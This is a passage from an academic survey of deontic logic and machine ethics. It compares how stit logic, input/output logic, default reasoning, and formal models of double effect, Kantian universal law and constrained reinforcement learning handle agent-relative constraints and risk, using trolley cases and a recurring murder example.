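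The agency operator doesn't require a ranking. One could only mark some histories as ideal at each moment. According to Nair, Horty argues that this captures what ought to be the case but not what an agent ought to do. Horty's own theory, published in 2001, assigns each history a number for how good it is and compares acts by dominance. One act weakly dominates another if, whatever the other agents do, every history it leaves open is at least as good as every history the other act leaves open. It strictly dominates the other if it also isn't weakly dominated in return. An act is optimal if no alternative strictly dominates it, and an agent ought to see to it that *p* if every optimal act guarantees *p*.

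If a history's value depends only on how few murders it contains, the table shows that neither of Mary's acts dominates the other. Murdering is better if both of the others keep their plans, and refraining is better if neither does, so Mary may do either. Sally and Tim ought to abandon their plans, because doing so is never worse and sometimes better. If we score histories in Mary's own way, murdering always scores −10 and refraining never scores below −2, so she ought to refrain. An operator that mentions Mary lets us express her duty, but whether she has that duty still depends on how we value histories.

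Dominance is a very cautious rule. At the moment of the wedding invitation, accepting leaves open histories worth 10 and −5, and declining leads to 2, so neither act dominates. Nair points out that on this analysis it isn't even true that the man ought to avoid accepting and misbehaving. Horty avoids this result by evaluating whole strategies, such as accepting now and behaving later, and so reaches the possibilist's verdict.

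Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, who were interested in responsibility, later added beliefs to the theory and defined an "ought" by maximizing expected utility. In their example, an anaesthetist kills a patient who has recently eaten, because a mistake in the chart led her to believe the patient's stomach was empty. Given her beliefs, she did what she ought to have done. The new rule also changes what Mary ought to do. Suppose only the number of murders matters and Mary thinks each of the others will keep their plan with probability *p*. Refraining then leads to 2*p* expected murders, compared with one if she murders. If *p* is greater than one half, she ought to murder, although under dominance she was free not to.

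### Deriving duties from norms

All these systems start with worlds or histories. Another approach starts with the norms. One motive for it is that conflicts cause trouble even for a logic that lets obligations combine only when they are consistent. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, derive an absurd duty as follows:

1. You ought to meet Sam for a drink.
2. You ought not to meet Sam for a drink.
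3. You ought to meet Sam for a drink or throw him into a canal. (From 1, by inheritance.)
4. You ought to do what 3 requires without meeting Sam for a drink. (From 2 and 3, which are consistent.)
5. You ought to throw Sam into a canal. (From 4, by inheritance.)

We can't simply give up these inferences, because good arguments rely on them. If the law requires Smith to join the army or do alternative service, and her religion forbids her to join the army, she ought to do alternative service. Van der Torre and Tan separate the cases by letting a logician combine obligations before weakening them, but not after. Bas van Fraassen, who raised the problem in 1973, wondered whether solving it required a language that could refer to the imperatives themselves.

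Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, takes up that idea. A norm is a pair (*a*, *x*), read as "if *a*, then *x* ought to be so". The pair is neither true nor false. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, gives the simplest rule for deriving obligations from a set of norms *N* and a set of facts *A*:

out₁(*N*, *A*) = Cn(*N*(Cn(*A*)))

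Here Cn(*A*) is everything that follows logically from the facts. Applying *N* gives the second member of every norm whose first member is among those consequences, and the outer Cn adds whatever follows from the results. Stronger versions can reason by cases or feed obligations back in as inputs. The facts don't automatically enter the output, so it isn't contradictory for a person to commit a murder and still have a duty not to murder.

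Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you find a child drowning in a pond. The facts are *p* (you promised) and *c* (a child is drowning). The norms are (*p*, *d*), to have dinner with your friend, and (*c*, *s*), to save the child. The simple rule yields both *d* and *s*, but you can't do both.

A *constrained* version of the logic prevents this. It considers every set of norms whose output is consistent with given constraints and that can't be enlarged without losing that consistency. Here the constraint is that you can't do both, so one set contains only the promise norm and the other only the rescue norm. We can then accept everything that either set yields, which leaves two incompatible duties, or only what both yield, which is that you ought to dine or save the child. Neither set yields a duty to throw anyone into a canal. In Chisholm's case, the constraint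 is that the man doesn't help. The norm requiring him to help drops out, and the logic yields a duty not to tell his neighbours. But it no longer lists the duty he has broken, which is in principle still in force.

Nothing so far favours saving the child over keeping the dinner promise. One remedy is to rank the norms, as Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017) do in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*. Their "greedy" procedure repeatedly applies the highest-ranked applicable norm that doesn't introduce an inconsistency. If the rescue norm ranks higher, it applies first and blocks the promise norm, so you ought to save the child.

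Ranking the norms doesn't always settle what to do, as the same authors show with a puzzle about a corporal. A captain orders that the heating be on in winter. A major, who outranks the captain, orders that the window stay closed in winter. A colonel, who outranks both, orders that the window be open whenever the heating is on. It is winter, and three procedures lead to three results:

| Procedure | Duties | Whose order gives way |
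|---|---|---|
| Greedy | heating on, window closed | the colonel's |
| Reduction | heating on, window open | the major's |
| Optimization | window closed | the captain's |

The greedy procedure starts with winter as the only fact, so the colonel's order doesn't apply until the corporal has a duty to keep the window closed. Reduction starts with a guess at the final set of duties, treats every order that would then apply as unconditional, and checks whether applying these orders by rank produces the same set. Optimization first selects, from the top rank down, orders that the corporal can obey together. The colonel's and major's orders are compatible as long as the heating is off, so the captain's order is excluded. Someone who ranks norms therefore also needs a rule for using the ranking, just as someone with a utility function needs a decision rule.

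### Reasons as defaults

Horty (2012) approaches conflicts through reasons. He adapts default logic, which Raymond Reiter invented for reasoning with rules that have exceptions, such as the rule that birds can fly. A default lets us infer *Y* from *X* unless something defeats the inference. Horty takes *X* to be a reason for *Y*, and he orders defaults by the strength of these reasons.

Knoks, in *Moral Principles*, applies a simplified form of this theory to the promise and the drowning child. The facts are again *p* and *c*. One default leads from *p* to *d*, and a stronger one leads from *c* to *s*. The theory then works in three steps:

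1. Find the defaults whose conditions the facts satisfy. Here both defaults qualify.
2. Set aside any of these that conflicts with another of at least equal strength. The promise default goes, because the rescue default is stronger.
3. Whatever follows from the remaining conclusions is what you ought to do. So you ought to save the child.

The order of strength can differ in another situation. A promise to a dying relative might outweigh a stranger's need for directions. But Knoks assumes that whenever two defaults conflict, one is at least as strong as the other, which rules out dilemmas.

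The simplified theory handles ties poorly. If two children are drowning and you can save only one, the two defaults may be equally strong. Each then eliminates the other, so the theory doesn't even imply that you ought to save one child or the other. Reiter's original logic does better because it can return several sets of conclusions. *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes such a set, called an "extension", as one that consistently maximizes the defaults. One extension includes saving the first child and the other includes saving the second, so both imply that you save one of them.

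A reason can also lose its force without being outweighed. Nair and Horty give the example of Eric, who says that Tweety is a bird. If you learn that Eric can't tell birds from other things, you no longer have a reason to believe him, even though nothing suggests that Tweety isn't a bird. Following John Pollock, they call this *undercutting*. Similarly, if your friend releases you from your promise to come to dinner, you have no duty to come, even if you have nothing better to do. A ranking of outcomes can match this verdict by treating dinner with and without the release as different outcomes, but it doesn't represent the release as cancelling a reason.

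### What a priority orders

Both systems settle the rescue by ordering norms or reasons rather than outcomes. If Mary has a default against murdering and a weaker default in favour of preventing each murder that someone else plans, she ought not to murder, even if a thousand people are planning murders. This is because the theory compares defaults one against another and never adds up their strengths. With her utilities of −10 and −1, by contrast, Mary had to murder once this would prevent eleven murders.

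This suits an absolutist. A moderate deontologist needs something more, such as a default that is stronger than the ban on murder but applies only when very many lives are at stake. Another option is to let reasons accumulate, but Nair and Horty count accumulation among the questions that Pollock's and Horty's theories leave unresolved.

Even the priority is unnecessary. Knoks compares the default theory with one in which moral principles contain their own exceptions. The promise principle becomes "if you have promised to dine, you ought to dine, unless a child needs your help". When a child needs help, the principle doesn't apply, so there is no conflict for a ranking to settle. Knoks proves that the theory with priorities is equivalent to a fragment of the theory with exceptions. So obligation can be defined without ranking worlds, norms or reasons, although a realistic principle might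 need a very long list of exceptions.

Starting from norms doesn't guarantee the right verdict about Mary, however. Suppose we give the constrained input/output logic three norms, which separately forbid Mary, Sally and Tim to murder, and add the constraint that if Mary refrains, the other two will murder. One maximal set contains only Mary's norm, and the other contains Sally's and Tim's. The second set yields the result that Mary murders because, as in standard deontic logic, the norms specify what should happen but not whose task it is. If we derive Mary's duties only from norms addressed to her, she ought to refrain.

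Norms can also generate a ranking of worlds. In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, Parent (2026) counts one world as at least as good as another if every norm violated in the first is also violated in the second. He developed this ranking in response to an objection by Horty to the Hansson–Lewis account. Suppose you ought not to eat with your fingers, but ought to do so if you are eating asparagus. On the Hansson–Lewis account, you don't eat with your fingers in any of the best worlds, so you don't eat asparagus in them either, and it follows that you ought not to eat asparagus. The account treats eating asparagus with your fingers as a violation of the general norm, when it should be an exception.

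On Parent's ranking, eating asparagus with your fingers violates nothing, because the specific norm about asparagus suspends the general ban on eating with your fingers. With this ranking alone, the general ban would disappear, since some worlds in which you eat with your fingers would be as good as any. Parent therefore adds a second ranking, by how normal the worlds are, and evaluates each obligation in the most normal relevant worlds. He also shows that the obligation part of his system can be translated faithfully into constrained input/output logic, so the two approaches are more similar than they seem.

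A ranking of this kind compares worlds by whether one's set of violations includes the other's, not by the number of violations. If Mary murders, she violates one norm, and if she refrains, Sally and Tim violate two others. Neither set includes the other, so the worlds are incomparable, and on Parent's definition Mary ought to murder and also ought not to. The ranking is derived from the norms, so it can't resolve a conflict that they leave unresolved.

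## How do existing formal systems encode deontological principles?

Norms give Mary a duty only once someone specifies whom they apply to and how they interact. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build machines capable of moral reasoning, have had to specify these details because a program can't run without them. Several of their systems encode principles that philosophers classify as deontological, and the role of utilities differs from system to system.

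### Double effect as four conditions

The doctrine of double effect holds that a harm may be permissible as a side effect of a proportionate good, but not as an intended means to it. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) turns the doctrine into conditions that a theorem prover can check, and tests them on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people on a track. In the switch case, the agent can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing one person in front of it, which kills that person.

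Their language adds operators to first-order logic for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do at a given time. They reject possible-worlds semantics and give the operators their meaning through rules of proof, so no ranking of worlds underlies obligation. Utilities enter separately, through a function μ that gives each effect a number at each moment. Effects with positive numbers are good and effects with negative numbers are bad. An act at time *t* complies with the doctrine if it meets four conditions:

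- *F1*: The background information doesn't imply that the act is forbidden.
- *F2*: The act's net utility, up to some time horizon *H*, is greater than a positive threshold γ.
- *F3*: The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
- *F4*: No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

Net utility for F2 is the total μ of the effects the act starts minus the total μ of the effects it ends, summed over every moment from *t* + 1 to *H*.

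In the simulations, each person's being dead has utility −1, everything else has utility 0, and γ is 0.5. Read strictly, F2 then gives switching a negative sum, because switching starts one death and doesn't end any, as the two people on the main track are still alive. F2 gives the intended result if deaths that the act prevents count as effects that it ends. Once all the deaths would have happened, each further moment contributes −1 − (−2) = 1, so both switching and pushing pass if the horizon is long enough. With a very short horizon, pushing would fail, because the man on the footbridge dies before the trolley would have reached the other two.

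Both acts pass F1 because the background information contains no ban on killing. It does contain an explicit duty to save the two people. From the agent's belief in this duty, the logic infers an intention to save them. It doesn't infer an intention that the third person die, so both acts pass F3 too.

The two cases differ only in F4. To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program deletes every statement that mentions the things involved in the bad effect and checks whether the good effect still follows. If it deletes the statements about the person on the side track, switching still saves the other two. If it deletes those about the person on the footbridge, nothing stops the trolley. His death therefore counts as a means, and pushing him violates the doctrine.

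This test checks whether the agent needs the person, rather than the person's death. Deleting the man would have the same result even if he could survive the collision and still stop the trolley. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition is "far from perfect" and becomes less intuitive when two effects involve the same object.

We can encode Mary's choice the same way. If she commits murder, one person dies instead of two, so her act can pass F2 just as switching does. But she would be using her victim's death to stop Sally and Tim, so F4 rules out her act, however many murders they have planned. Although the utility function here gives no special weight to what Mary does herself, the system still captures her constraint, because high utility can't make up for failing another condition. A moderate deontologist would need to add an exception to F4 for catastrophes.

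Intentions also capture some distinctions that utilities can't. Suppose two self-driving cars have the same utility function, and each must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Only the other car complies with the doctrine. We can't always infer an agent's intentions from its utilities, since most people would value winning a million dollars but don't intend to win it.

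The paper's informal version of the doctrine has a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to perform the act. The formal version leaves this out because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning. Without this condition, the doctrine doesn't compare the act with better alternatives, so switching would still satisfy the doctrine even if the agent could instead pull a brake and save all three people.

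### Does the doctrine stand above moral theories?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that the doctrine of double effect "in a sense rises above philosophical debates about which ethical theory is preferred". They cite experiments in which people's judgments about trolley cases fitted the doctrine whatever their ethical views, and they point out that intentions also matter in criminal law.

These reasons suggest that the doctrine is widely shared, but it still conflicts with some moral theories. It permits switching but forbids pushing the man. Utilitarians think the agent should push him, since pushing saves as many people as switching does. Someone who believes that one may never knowingly kill an innocent person thinks the agent shouldn't even switch.

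Users can change some of the system's inputs. An absolutist can add a ban on killing to the background information, and switching will then fail F1. But a utilitarian has no similar remedy, because F4 applies whatever utilities the user supplies, as long as the man's death counts as bad. To permit pushing him, a utilitarian would have to say that his death isn't bad, which no utilitarian believes. So the formalism contains a moral claim about using harm as a means.

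The doctrine can also conflict with common opinion. The 2017 version forbids you to throw *yourself* in front of the trolley to save the other two, because your death would be a means to a good effect. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes a revised version with an exception for agents who know that the bad effects fall only on themselves. The revised version also bases the conditions on prohibition and net utility on what the agent believes at the time.

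### Kant's universal law without utilities

In his Formula of the Universal Law, Immanuel Kant says that you should act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is a principle of the form "I will do this act for that purpose". *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents a logic that applies this formula without assigning a value to anything. The logic has operators for willing something, causing something and acting for a purpose. It classifies maxims, rather than acts alone, as "permissible", "impermissible" or "obligatory".

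Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant meant. Olson follows Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, who think a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted the same way. The logic tests a maxim by supposing that the agent wills both the maxim and its universal version. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible. Otherwise, it is permissible.

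In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers getting it from Jan by falsely promising to repay her. The universal version of her maxim is that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. The proof uses three background facts:

1. Someone else also wants travel money.
2. A promise to repay gets a person travel money only if the recipient believes it.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

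If Karli wills the universal version, she wills a world in which someone else makes a false promise (the first fact). Nobody in that world believes promises to repay (the third), so her own promise to Jan won't get her the money (the second). But in willing her maxim, she also wills that the promise does get her the money. In this logic, nobody can will something and its opposite, so her maxim is impermissible.

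These facts do not include the wrongness of lying, which is an attractive feature of the approach. But the third is much too strong, because it implies that a single false promise anywhere would destroy everyone's trust. Karli's own false promise to Jan would then be enough to stop Jan believing her, so we can derive the contradiction without supposing that everyone lies. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". If people stopped believing promises only when most were false, one lie would no longer be enough to derive the contradiction, and supposing that everyone lies would make a difference.

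Someone must also choose how the maxim describes the act. If Karli murders Jan, "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is true, but a maxim that describes the murder this way might pass. Olson thinks choosing the right description probably still takes some moral judgment.

The logic gives the right verdict on some murders. Suppose Karli plans to murder a rival candidate to get a job and keep it securely. If everyone with this purpose did the same, another candidate would murder Karli and she wouldn't keep the job, so her plan fails the test. The proof assumes that someone else wants the job, and that she can't keep it securely if somebody murders her. By contrast, a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life passes the test, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did this.

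A constraint forbids murder for any purpose, but the logic has to test each purpose separately. Mary's maxim would be to murder one person to prevent two murders. The logic forbids this only if her murder would fail to prevent the others in a world where everyone with her purpose also murdered someone. It isn't obvious that her murder would fail in that world, and Olson's background facts about jobs don't apply. Unless someone supplies a suitable fact, the logic permits Mary to murder. So a formalism can draw on Kant and use no utilities, yet still not capture the standard example of a constraint.

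The logic is better at representing duties that leave people some freedom. Suppose Karli never helps anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so if everyone followed her rule, nobody would help anybody. Since nobody can stay alive without some help, Karli would be dead and couldn't will anything. She must therefore help someone at some point, but the argument doesn't determine whom, when or how often.

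### Utility as the last test

Hooker and Kim, unlike Olson, keep utility maximization in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, but apply it only to acts that pass two other tests. They evaluate *action plans*, which have the form "if these reasons apply, I will do this act". In symbols, agent *a*'s plan is C(*a*) ⇒ A(*a*), where C stands for the reasons and A for the act.

According to their *generalization principle*, you must be able to rationally believe that your reasons could still apply, and that you could still do the act, if everyone with the same reasons did it:

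◇P(C(*a*) ∧ A(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*(C(*x*) ⇒ A(*x*)))

Here P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". Suppose you steal a watch because you want one and can get away with it. If everyone did this, shops would lock up their watches and you couldn't get away with it, so the plan fails.

As in Olson's logic, a plan that should fail the test could pass if it were described narrowly enough. An ambulance driver who is late for a meeting with the boss might plan to use the siren only when late for such a meeting in heavy traffic. This happens so rarely that the siren would still work if every ambulance driver did it. Hooker and Kim therefore require plans to state the agent's reasons as generally as is accurate. If the driver would also use the siren when late to collect the children, the real reason is that it's important to be on time, and a plan to use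 the siren for that reason fails the test.

Their *autonomy principle* forbids interfering with other people's action plans without informed consent. Suppose a pedestrian plans to cross the road if no cars are coming. Pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed doesn't violate her autonomy, because her plan never included crossing in front of a car. Stopping someone from carrying out an unethical plan isn't a violation either, so Mary may restrain Sally and Tim.

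The utility principle comes last. A plan satisfies it if the agent can rationally believe that no alternative that passes the other two tests has higher total expected utility. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) explain that utility in the moral sense is something intrinsically valuable, such as happiness, so the principle does add up welfare.

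Hooker and Kim argue that autonomy shouldn't just be another quantity to add. In their example, a company could please the media and raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. Under an earlier system by Anderson and Anderson, which gives duties numerical scores, if the lie benefits 10,000 shareholders by one unit each, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh the benefit. If there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why her autonomy should matter more when more people stand to gain from violating it. Mary's utilities of −10 and −1 have the same weakness.

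On Hooker and Kim's approach, murder violates the victim's autonomy, so Mary can't choose it however much utility it would produce. But the approach has trouble with options. In the painkiller case, giving the tablets away relieves more pain and seems to pass the other tests, so the approach implies that keeping them is wrong.

Requiring respect for autonomy may also create dilemmas. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) discusses a driver who must brake suddenly to avoid hitting a pedestrian, although the car behind may crash into hers. She can rationally believe that braking might injure nobody, even if this is improbable. She can't rationally believe the same about driving on, so failing to brake violates the pedestrian's autonomy. Now suppose Sally and Tim have planted bombs that Mary can stop only by committing murder. By the same reasoning, failing to stop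 the bombs seems to violate autonomy. Murder violates her victim's autonomy, so both options would be wrong. If Sally and Tim can still change their minds, however, Mary can rationally believe that refraining from murder might harm nobody, so refraining doesn't violate autonomy.

The modal logic is mostly a precise notation. Kim and colleagues say that they don't define a deductive system or a semantics. Their method turns a plan into a "test proposition", such as the claim that sirens would still speed up ambulances if drivers used them on every trip. Someone must then find out whether the proposition is true. Hooker and Kim had not automated this. People still had to identify the agent's reasons and decide what it was rational to believe. A possible next step was to simulate a world of agents with precisely defined plans.

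### Obligations that come from expected utility

In reinforcement learning, a program learns which acts bring the most reward. The result is a *policy*, which specifies an act for every state the program might be in. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) gives the example of a drone that carries biohazardous material across a city. The drone gets 10 points for being at the hospital and loses 1 point for being anywhere else, so it learns to take the shortest route. The designers also want it to avoid a children's playground. Wind can blow the drone off course, so they might require it to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75.

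Shea-Blymyer and Abbas express such requirements in Expected Act Utilitarianism, a form of stit logic. An agent ought to see to it that something is true if and only if every act with the highest expected utility guarantees it. Suppose an agent can bring about either A, worth 7, or B, worth 7.5. Then it ought to bring about B. If A were worth 10, it ought to bring about A instead.

Despite its name, the logic isn't committed to utilitarianism, since the utilities can be points for a delivery rather than anyone's welfare, but it makes every obligation depend on what maximizes some quantity. If the drone's most rewarding route passes over the playground, the drone has no obligation, relative to that reward, to avoid the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore provide one algorithm that checks whether an agent has a given obligation, and another that changes the agent's policy until it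 does what the obligation requires.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) separates the two sources of value more clearly. In its example, a home-care robot is rewarded for completing three tasks as quickly as possible: helping someone shower, preparing breakfast and reminding the person to take medication. The quickest order may conflict with norms, such as having breakfast after the shower on most days. The robot should choose the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the norms.

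Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts with any policy that satisfies the constraint. In each state, it discards acts that would make the probability of satisfying the constraint too low, and picks the most rewarding of the rest. It repeats this until the policy stops changing. They prove that, without random exploration, it reaches a policy that no permitted change to a single act can improve.

The tests of the algorithm used two small models with abstract rewards rather than moral cases. In a model with four states, the algorithm found the best permitted policy. In a grid with six states, where the robot had to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.3, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best permitted policy was worth 78.71. Occasional random choices can help the algorithm move on from such inferior policies. Under a stricter constraint, which required the robot to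 avoid a hazard on the way to its goal, the algorithm found the optimal policy in 42 of 100 runs at its best setting.

Mary's constraint could be that her probability of committing a murder must be zero. The reward could then count every murder equally, because the algorithm would discard any act of murder by Mary before comparing rewards. Much like Hooker and Kim's approach, this uses utility to choose among the remaining acts.

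The underlying logic explains the same constraint differently. If Mary ought to refrain, there must be a second utility function on which refraining is best. Makarova and Abbas call this function an implicit reward, but nobody specifies it. To construct it, we would need to know which courses of events deserve high utility, and the only available criterion is that they satisfy the constraint. Makarova and Abbas notice this circularity and say it seems to make the second utility function unnecessary, contrary to the basic idea that obligations in stit logic come from utilities. They add that this idea isn't essential, since van Berkel and Lyon (2019) developed a stit logic without utilities in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*.

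Ranking outcomes by copying a deontologist's verdicts is circular in the same way. The algorithm doesn't need the second utility function anyway, because it uses only the constraint. The proof that it works doesn't rely on stit logic.

### Six principles in one model

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) apply rival principles to the same description of a case, which makes for a useful comparison. They work with automated planners, programs that find a sequence of acts leading from an initial state to a goal. They add a function that assigns a number to each of the agent's acts and each fact about the world. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts and does not include the values of acts.

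In their trolley cases there are five people on the main track. Their survival is worth 5 and their deaths −5, while the sixth person's survival is worth 1 and his death −1. Whether the agent pulls the switch or pushes the man, the final state is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing leads to a state worth 1 − 5 = −4. Pulling the switch has a value of 0 as an act, and pushing the man has a value of −1. The six principles then give these verdicts:

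| Principle | What it requires of a plan | Pull the switch | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No act has a negative value | permissible | impermissible |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable state is better than the final one | permissible | permissible |
| Do no harm | The plan causes no harm | impermissible | impermissible |
| Asimov's first law | No alternative would have avoided any of the harms | impermissible | impermissible |
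| No instrumental harm | No harm is a means to the goal | permissible | impermissible |
| Double effect | Deontology and no instrumental harm, with good aims and a good result overall | permissible | impermissible |

Asimov's principle forbids doing nothing as well, so it turns both cases into dilemmas.

The deontological principle depends only on whether each act's value is negative, so it uses numbers without adding or comparing them. Later work replaces these values with a label. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) expresses the principle as a formula that is true when no act in the plan is bad. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), the utilitarian principle still requires comparing final states, but the deontological one needs only the label "bad".

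This principle captures Mary's constraint. Her plan contains only her own acts, so if we label murder as bad, she may not murder, whatever Sally and Tim do. In this model their murders would be outside events, which don't have values as acts, although the resulting deaths can still count as bad facts. The principle is therefore agent-relative without needing a separate ranking for each person. But someone has to decide which acts are bad without help from the model.

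Lindner and colleagues' version of double effect depends more on the numbers because it requires the final state to have a value greater than zero. If we use Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's values instead, with −1 for each death and 0 for survival, pulling the switch leads to a state with a value of −1 and becomes impermissible. The zero point here has moral significance, unlike that of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

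The test for means also depends on how the model represents the facts. A harm is a means if removing it from the effects of some acts in the plan would prevent the goal. In the footbridge case, the model represents the man's death and his position as a single fact, "dead on the track". Removing this fact leaves him on the bridge, so the trolley kills the five. If the model had separate facts for his death and his position, we could remove his death and leave his body on the track. The five would survive, so his death would no longer count as a means. Pushing him would still violate double effect, but only because the modeller gave pushing a negative value.

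The principles also differ in how hard they are to check. A program can check the deontological principle by reading through the acts in the plan, but to check the utilitarian principle, it must rule out a better state among all those it could reach. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Double effect is probably easier to check but still hard, because a program may need to remove several effects together to find a means. For example, if a lamp and a candle both light a room, removing only one leaves the room lit. Lindner and colleagues criticize Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's proposal for planners because it doesn't consider such combinations.

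The table compares the part that utilities play in each system:

| System | Role of utilities | What can rule out an act | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | One test among several | A prohibition, a bad intention, harm as a means or too little net benefit | Automated checks of two trolley cases |
| Olson | Absent | A contradiction in willing the maxim and its universal version | Proofs for three maxims |
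| Hooker and Kim | One test among several, applied last | Failure to generalize, interference with others' plans or less utility than a permitted alternative | Worked examples |
| Makarova and Abbas | Basis of obligation in the logic, with a separate reward for the task | Too low a probability of satisfying the constraint | Two small simulated models |
| Lindner and colleagues, deontology | Absent in substance, since a label could replace the numbers | A bad act in the plan | Two trolley cases |
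| Lindner and colleagues, utilitarianism | Basis of obligation | A better reachable state | Two trolley cases |
| Lindner and colleagues, double effect | One test among several | A bad act, a bad aim, harm as a means or a final state that isn't good overall | Two trolley cases |

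## What becomes of a prohibition when outcomes are uncertain?

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm could enforce a ban on murder by discarding every act that gives Mary any chance of committing murder. Enforcing a ban on killing in the same way would rule out most of ordinary life, since even driving to the shops carries a small risk of killing someone.

The rule "do not kill" doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and putting it into a logic of obligation doesn't help. In standard deontic logic, the rule means that nobody kills anyone in any ideal world. If this is the only norm, driving to the shops is permissible because there are ideal worlds in which someone drives there and hits nobody. By the same reasoning, it is permissible to aim a revolver with one bullet at a stranger and pull the trigger, because there are ideal worlds in which someone does this and the chamber is empty.

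Decision theory handles uncertainty by weighting each outcome by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses an example by Frank Jackson. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She knows that A isn't the best drug, yet she should clearly prescribe it. If relief is worth 8, a cure 10 and death −1,000, A has an expected value of about 8, whereas B and C each have an expected value of −495.

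Philosophers say that prescribing the drug that would in fact cure the patient is *objectively* right but, given what Jill knows, *subjectively* wrong. To decide how to act, people need guidance about what is subjectively right. Lazar, writing as a deontologist in *Duty and Doubt*, grants that consequentialists appear to have an advantage here because standard decision theory fits their view so well. This is probably the best argument that a moral formalism needs decision theory.

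### Three ways to encode an absolute ban

Suppose an engineer can clear a blocked road with explosives in two ways. One has a 1% chance of killing a bystander and the other has a 2% chance. Other things being equal, she should choose the safer method.

One way to encode an absolute ban on killing is to give killing infinite disvalue. As Tarsney explains in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Colyvan, Cox and Steele's *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* represents absolutist theories by assigning −∞ to the outcome of any absolutely prohibited act and +∞ to the outcome of any absolutely obligatory one. But 1% of −∞ and 2% of −∞ are both −∞, so the engineer's two methods come out equally bad, and as bad as killing someone for certain. If every act has some chance of violating an absolute prohibition and some chance of fulfilling an absolute duty, the expected utility of each is ∞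 − ∞, which is undefined.

Colyvan, Cox and Steele use the infinities only to represent the fact that nothing else can outweigh the duty. They don't mean that a Kantian refuses to lie because lies are infinitely bad. The representation works well enough when the outcomes are certain.

Under lexical priority, the engineer first minimizes the probability of killing and uses everything else only to break ties, so she correctly prefers the method with a 1% risk to the one with a 2% risk. But she must also prefer a 1% risk to a 1.0001% risk, even if the riskier method would get medicine through in time to save a thousand people's sight. Two real acts rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the other considerations would almost never affect her choice.

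A probability threshold is more flexible. Suppose any act with more than a 5% chance of killing an innocent person is wrong, and smaller risks are permissible if the benefits are large enough. The engineer may then use either method. But if she clears two roads, and each explosion carries an independent 4% risk of killing someone, the chance that she kills someone is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%. Each explosion is permissible, but their combined risk exceeds the threshold. After ten such explosions, the chance is about 34%.

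### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used this problem to argue against absolutism. In their example, two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers to protect their victims, but absolutely forbids killing people who endanger others innocently.

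Suppose each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. With a threshold of 5%, you ought to shoot the first skier and you ought to shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 7.84%, so you ought not to shoot both. This is a contradiction in standard deontic logic, where the two separate obligations imply that you ought to shoot both.

Jackson and Smith object to a theory that assesses one shot at a time. If you were a good enough shot to kill both skiers with one bullet, that single act would carry a 7.84% risk, so the theory would seem to permit killing both skiers only if you used two bullets.

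In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) bases a similar argument on a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases like one where cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both detonates it.

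Huemer also argues against consequentialists who believe in lexical priorities. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor could support two struggling artists or give the money to the poor. If each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold, each gift to an artist is a mistake when considered separately, but the donor should make the two gifts together. The problem therefore comes from giving something absolute priority, whether or not the theory contains constraints.

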